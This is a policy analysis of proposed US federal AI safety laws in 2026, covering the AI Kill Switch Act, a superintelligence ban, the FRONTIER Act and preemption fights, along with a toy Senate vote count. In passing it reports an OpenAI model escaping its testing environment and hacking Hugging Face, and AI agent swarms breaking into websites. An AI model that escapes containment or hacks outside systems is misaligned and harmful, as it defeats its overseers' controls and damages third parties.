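Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, focused on what happens after something goes wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies earning at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems to be able to cut off users or shut a system down completely, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a shutdown, which the company would have to obey during any appeal.

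The bill's definition of an incident has an awkward gap. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the OpenAI model that escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, but the bill excludes events during "structured testing". A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, and might well win. It would still be better to settle the point in the bill's text than in court during an emergency.

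Sanders and Casar want much broader restrictions on AI than Hawley and Blumenthal do. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would stop all advanced AI development until a new agency had written rules and a procedure for reviewing models. It would also permanently ban any system that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of 2026 arguably meet that description already, in which case the ban would apply to products now on sale. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, requiring that a system also be able to work by itself for long periods and have the potential to alter itself in ways that escape human control.

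On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. Both proposals responded to rogue AI, but only the Sanders-Casar plan had penalties, including 20 years in prison.

The newest House proposal is at an earlier stage than any bill in the table. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline for a broad safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They started again with an outline four months after the FRONTIER Act, so they presumably did not think that act had settled the matter.

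### Why Democrats, unions and safety groups opposed the June draft

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

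Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, but said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That softer term also appears in the section's title in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call noted that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that all three frontier laws could be preempted. The softer term had some basis, because state attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the federal standards.

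Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". States can add stricter rules to a federal floor, but under a ceiling they have to wait for Congress, however badly the federal rules work. ARI was running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, before she released the text.

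Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but thought it would remove more protection at the state level than it would add nationally. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and cited state child safety laws as an example of what Americans would lose.

That example may not have been the best one, because the draft exempted laws on how people use or deploy AI, and many child-safety laws are of that kind. But the line between use and development is hard to draw. A state that forbids chatbots from having sexual conversations with children is regulating use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. Critics therefore had some reason to worry that the clause would reach further than its sponsors intended.

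The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed preemption. The House Democrats' commission on AI, which Lieu leads with Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, rejected the draft on the day it appeared because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The commission added that the draft could not even be a basis for productive dialogue, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

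Lieu said the statement did not speak for the party's leaders. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but said Congress works by building consensus and his commission would finish its own framework by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". A party that expects to win an election has less reason to accept a compromise before it. The Democrats did win the midterms, which improved their bargaining position, but Trump could still veto a bill.

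The draft did not win over Republican leaders either. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted preemption but said he would look to Energy and Commerce Committee Chairman Brett Guthrie rather than Obernolte for an AI bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. Analysts at the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

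### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part of the draft on frontier models, and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed preemption considerably. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), states could not impose new duties on developers concerning independent auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, but would keep laws that protect minors, govern the use of AI or apply to everyone.

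The duties rise with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks. Large developers would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records at any time.

The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic's later draft bill would have required the department to persuade a judge before suspending a model.

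The revisions won some people over. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock, who later sharply criticised Anthropic's draft, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

Carson was less impressed, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* quotes him as saying that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market in licensed evaluators would take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act also omitted the June draft's three-year limit on preemption, after which states would have regained their powers unless Congress acted again. States would now regain them only if Congress repealed the preemption clause, and 41 senators could block a repeal.

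Carson also objected that the developer would decide whether to release a risky model. The act requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether its model meets that standard. An evaluator can dispute the judgment afterwards, and the government can step in if disaster is imminent. For people who object to company authority, this is a serious weakness, because a company that stands to earn billions from a release has an incentive to overestimate the benefits.

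The sponsors also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could report an incident through a confidential federal channel and then be fired for it.

The calculation threshold, which matches Hawley and Blumenthal's, is another weakness. Commerce officials could raise it by rule, but the summary gives them no power to lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall outside the act until Congress amended it. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Energy Department propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

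Most of these problems look fixable. For example, the bill could delay preemption until the first evaluators have licences, and Obernolte and Trahan have already written the whistleblower clause once. But the House did not reach the stage of bargaining over such changes in the months after the bill's introduction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two committees on 23 July, with no further action.

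### Where the alliance divides

Sanders and Bannon disagree about how much freedom the president's officials should have. Sanders wants Congress to create an enforcer, while Bannon would rather have Trump act. Both approaches would depend on the president, since every bill in the table relies on officials the president can normally dismiss. So would Sanders's plan for public ownership of AI companies. Roll Call reports that Sanders suggested letting the president nominate public representatives to the companies' boards, with the Senate's approval.

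On 12 June Anthropic's two strongest models went offline because of an export-control order from the Commerce Department. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu argued that the government had improvised with a trade law never meant for AI emergencies, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". A supporter of Bannon's approach could draw the opposite lesson, because the executive branch had stopped two models while Congress was still collecting comments on a draft.

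Both lessons are partly right. Officials acted quickly, but an administration hostile to Anthropic could use the same power to punish the company. The FRONTIER Act would address this by requiring federal officials to follow its procedure whenever they restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Lieu and Moran's bill would leave officials more discretion and would act through the government's cybersecurity agency, which some politicians already object to.

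Presidential control also achieves little if the president does not want to use it. Trump's order of 2 June expressly rejected compulsory licensing or approval before release and gave the government 30 days of early access to some models, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The Trump allies who had asked him for mandatory approval in May would have needed Congress to overrule him.

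The alliance is also divided over China. Sanders wants an international agreement, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American technology. Yet the release from Sanders's office lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad. An earlier bill from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, would have restricted advanced chip exports to countries without adequate AI safety laws. Such restrictions could put pressure on China to agree to a treaty, since it could get the chips by adopting rules. Bannon would presumably object to resuming the exports.

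Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, has called for both an AI pause and a chip ban. A politician can support both, but the two positions may conflict once someone has to decide what to offer China in return for signing an agreement to pause.

The choice between a ban and testing is easier for the alliance to postpone, because people who want a ban can usually vote for tests. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, endorsed the kill switch bill as "a great step in the right direction" while asking for more. Supporters of testing would find it harder to vote for a ban, since Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would produce evidence about whether a ban is necessary, and Sanders and Casar would impose one before that evidence was available.

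Preemption divides the alliance's members less than it separates them from the other legislators whose votes they need. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills would not override state AI laws, which suits progressives and populist Republicans. But business-minded Republicans have little reason to support either bill, because companies would have to obey federal rules on top of the state ones. Obernolte and Trahan offered these Republicans preemption in exchange for federal rules, and lost Democratic support as a result.

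### A toy Senate

An example with invented numbers shows how these disagreements add up. Suppose the Senate has 25 progressives, 25 moderate Democrats, 12 populist Republicans and 38 business Republicans. Everyone except the business Republicans, 62 senators in all, wants binding tests for frontier models.

| Bill in the toy example | Progressives | Moderate Democrats | Populist Republicans | Business Republicans | Total |
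| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding tests alone | 25 | 25 | 12 | 0 | 62 |
| Tests and a treaty with China | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tests under presidential control and a chip cut-off | 0 | 25 | 12 | 0 | 37 |
| Light rules that override state laws | 0 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 53 |

Populists won't support a bill that includes the treaty, and progressives won't support one that gives the president control. A bill with light rules gains 15 moderates who think a weak national standard is better than none. Although 62 senators agree on tests, none of these three bills gets the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

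To pass the tests alone, sponsors can leave China out of the bill, as Hawley and Blumenthal did, but they still have to name an enforcer, because someone has to collect the fines. The signers of the Pro-Human declaration could avoid that choice because they were not writing a bill. If the progressives insist on an independent agency and the populists insist on the president, the sponsors will again lose the 62 votes.

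Even if the blocs agreed on who should enforce the law and all 62 senators voted yes, the president, who sides with the business Republicans, would veto the bill. The Senate would then be five votes short of the 67 needed to override him.

The light bill needs seven more votes, but the president would sign it. Its sponsors could try to win over seven of the ten remaining moderates by adding a child-safety provision. The federal law most likely to pass in the example would override the state laws that progressives defended in 2025. Progressives may therefore prefer no federal law at all, which helps explain their hostility to preemption.

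Real senators do not vote in blocs, and some business Republicans would oppose preemption out of loyalty to their states. The example is mainly useful for separating two obstacles. Disagreement within the alliance keeps most of its bills below 60 votes, and the president can stop the one bill that gets past 60.

### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 Congress had better reasons to act than at any time since the moratorium. Sanders announced his superintelligence ban on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, and Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators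 from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their testing bill, which was nearly a year old. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Lieu, Trahan and Obernolte also promoting their bills again. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses whose aims included a federal framework.

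Republican leaders did not act. On 13 September House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. The next day Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy.

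The question was fair, and critics of regulatory capture had been asking it for years. They mostly concluded that someone other than the companies should write the rules, but Trump concluded that there should be hardly any. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary Accord with the same companies.

By 28 September, in the Senate's last week before the elections, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

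Solender suggests that Congress still passes large bipartisan laws in times of crisis, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But President Biden wanted all three, and two of them gave members new factories or bridges to announce at home. In September 2026, the president would have opposed an AI safety law, and it would have given members no local projects to announce.

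Leaders who disliked regulation kept AI bills off the floor, and disagreement among the supporters of regulation made that easier. The best evidence about which obstacle mattered more comes from September, when Hawley and Blumenthal could not get a vote on a short bill that avoided China and state laws and had a conservative and a liberal behind it. If disagreement between left and right were the whole explanation, one would expect their bills to reach the floor and fail there. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, which would have required only a handful of Republicans if every Democrat had signed. But the Democrats' AI commission had rejected the June draft and was still writing its own plan.

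### A narrow law that did pass

Congress can legislate on AI when the subject is narrow enough. Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, three days before the House first passed the moratorium. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Ted Cruz and Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, sponsored it, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. The Senate passed it without a recorded objection, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, with Thomas Massie voting against it.

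The Take It Down Act avoided the disputes that divide the alliance. Existing agencies could enforce it, and it did not concern China. Supporters did not have to decide whether AI should be slower or safer, because the act punishes people who post intimate images without consent and regulates the platforms that host them, leaving the developers of image generators almost untouched. The victims were often teenage girls, and Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, so Republicans could vote for it without fear of offending the president.

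Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful images to meet the deadline. The objection had little effect on the vote, probably because few politicians wanted to defend it to victims' parents.

Even a narrow bill can stall. The DEFIANCE Act, from the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. It deals with nearly the same harm and passed the Senate easily on 13 January 2026, but the House had still not passed it seven months later, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026).

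These bills also do little to limit company authority. Legislators can punish a teenager who posts a fake nude without taking any decision away from the company whose model produced it. Congress could build a respectable record on AI by passing more such laws and still leave companies to decide how they test and release their models.

### Prospects in the 2027 Congress

All the bills in the table will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Some committees will be friendlier. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where a Democrat will replace Cruz as chair. Democratic leaders will also decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers, which removes the obstacle that stopped Hawley and Blumenthal in September.

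Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) think the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. They see a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the vote as a sign that investors expected a change.

Members have also proposed new bodies to prepare legislation. Moran, Beyer and the California Democrat George Whitesides are launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus can help members learn about a subject and find partners, but it cannot approve a bill. Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee, which the House could create by majority vote.

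Slotkin has a larger idea, a joint committee of both chambers like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee could send bills to the House and the Senate, so one group of specialists handled nearly all nuclear legislation. With a similar committee for AI, sponsors could avoid having a bill sent to two House committees on the same day, as the FRONTIER Act was. But critics came to see the atomic committee as a promoter of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A small group of members who talk to the same few companies every week is also easy for those companies to capture.

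Even without passing a law, a committee majority can subpoena executives and internal safety reports, which requires neither 60 Senate votes nor the president's signature. If Democrats had controlled the committees earlier in 2026, they could have demanded the warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed.

Legislation will still be difficult. To end a filibuster, Democrats will need at least four Republicans and all 56 of their own senators, from Sanders to the new members from Kansas and South Carolina. In the toy Senate, suppose moderate Democrats take six seats from business Republicans. Binding tests alone would then have 68 votes, one more than needed to override a veto, but only if all 12 invented populists defied a president of their own party. If only four did, the same number that led the opposition to the moratorium, the tests would have exactly the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

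A bill like the FRONTIER Act could be a compromise between Trump, who wants a national standard that overrides state laws, and Democrats, who want binding safety rules. Trump would have to accept compulsory evaluations, which he has so far refused, and Democrats would have to give up some of the state authority they protected in 2025. Democrats may be less willing to do that now that they control both chambers and no longer have to fear a Republican moratorium.

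Supporters of regulation could also copy Scalise and attach their tests to the annual defence bill, which Trump would be reluctant to veto. But he vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it left in place Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.
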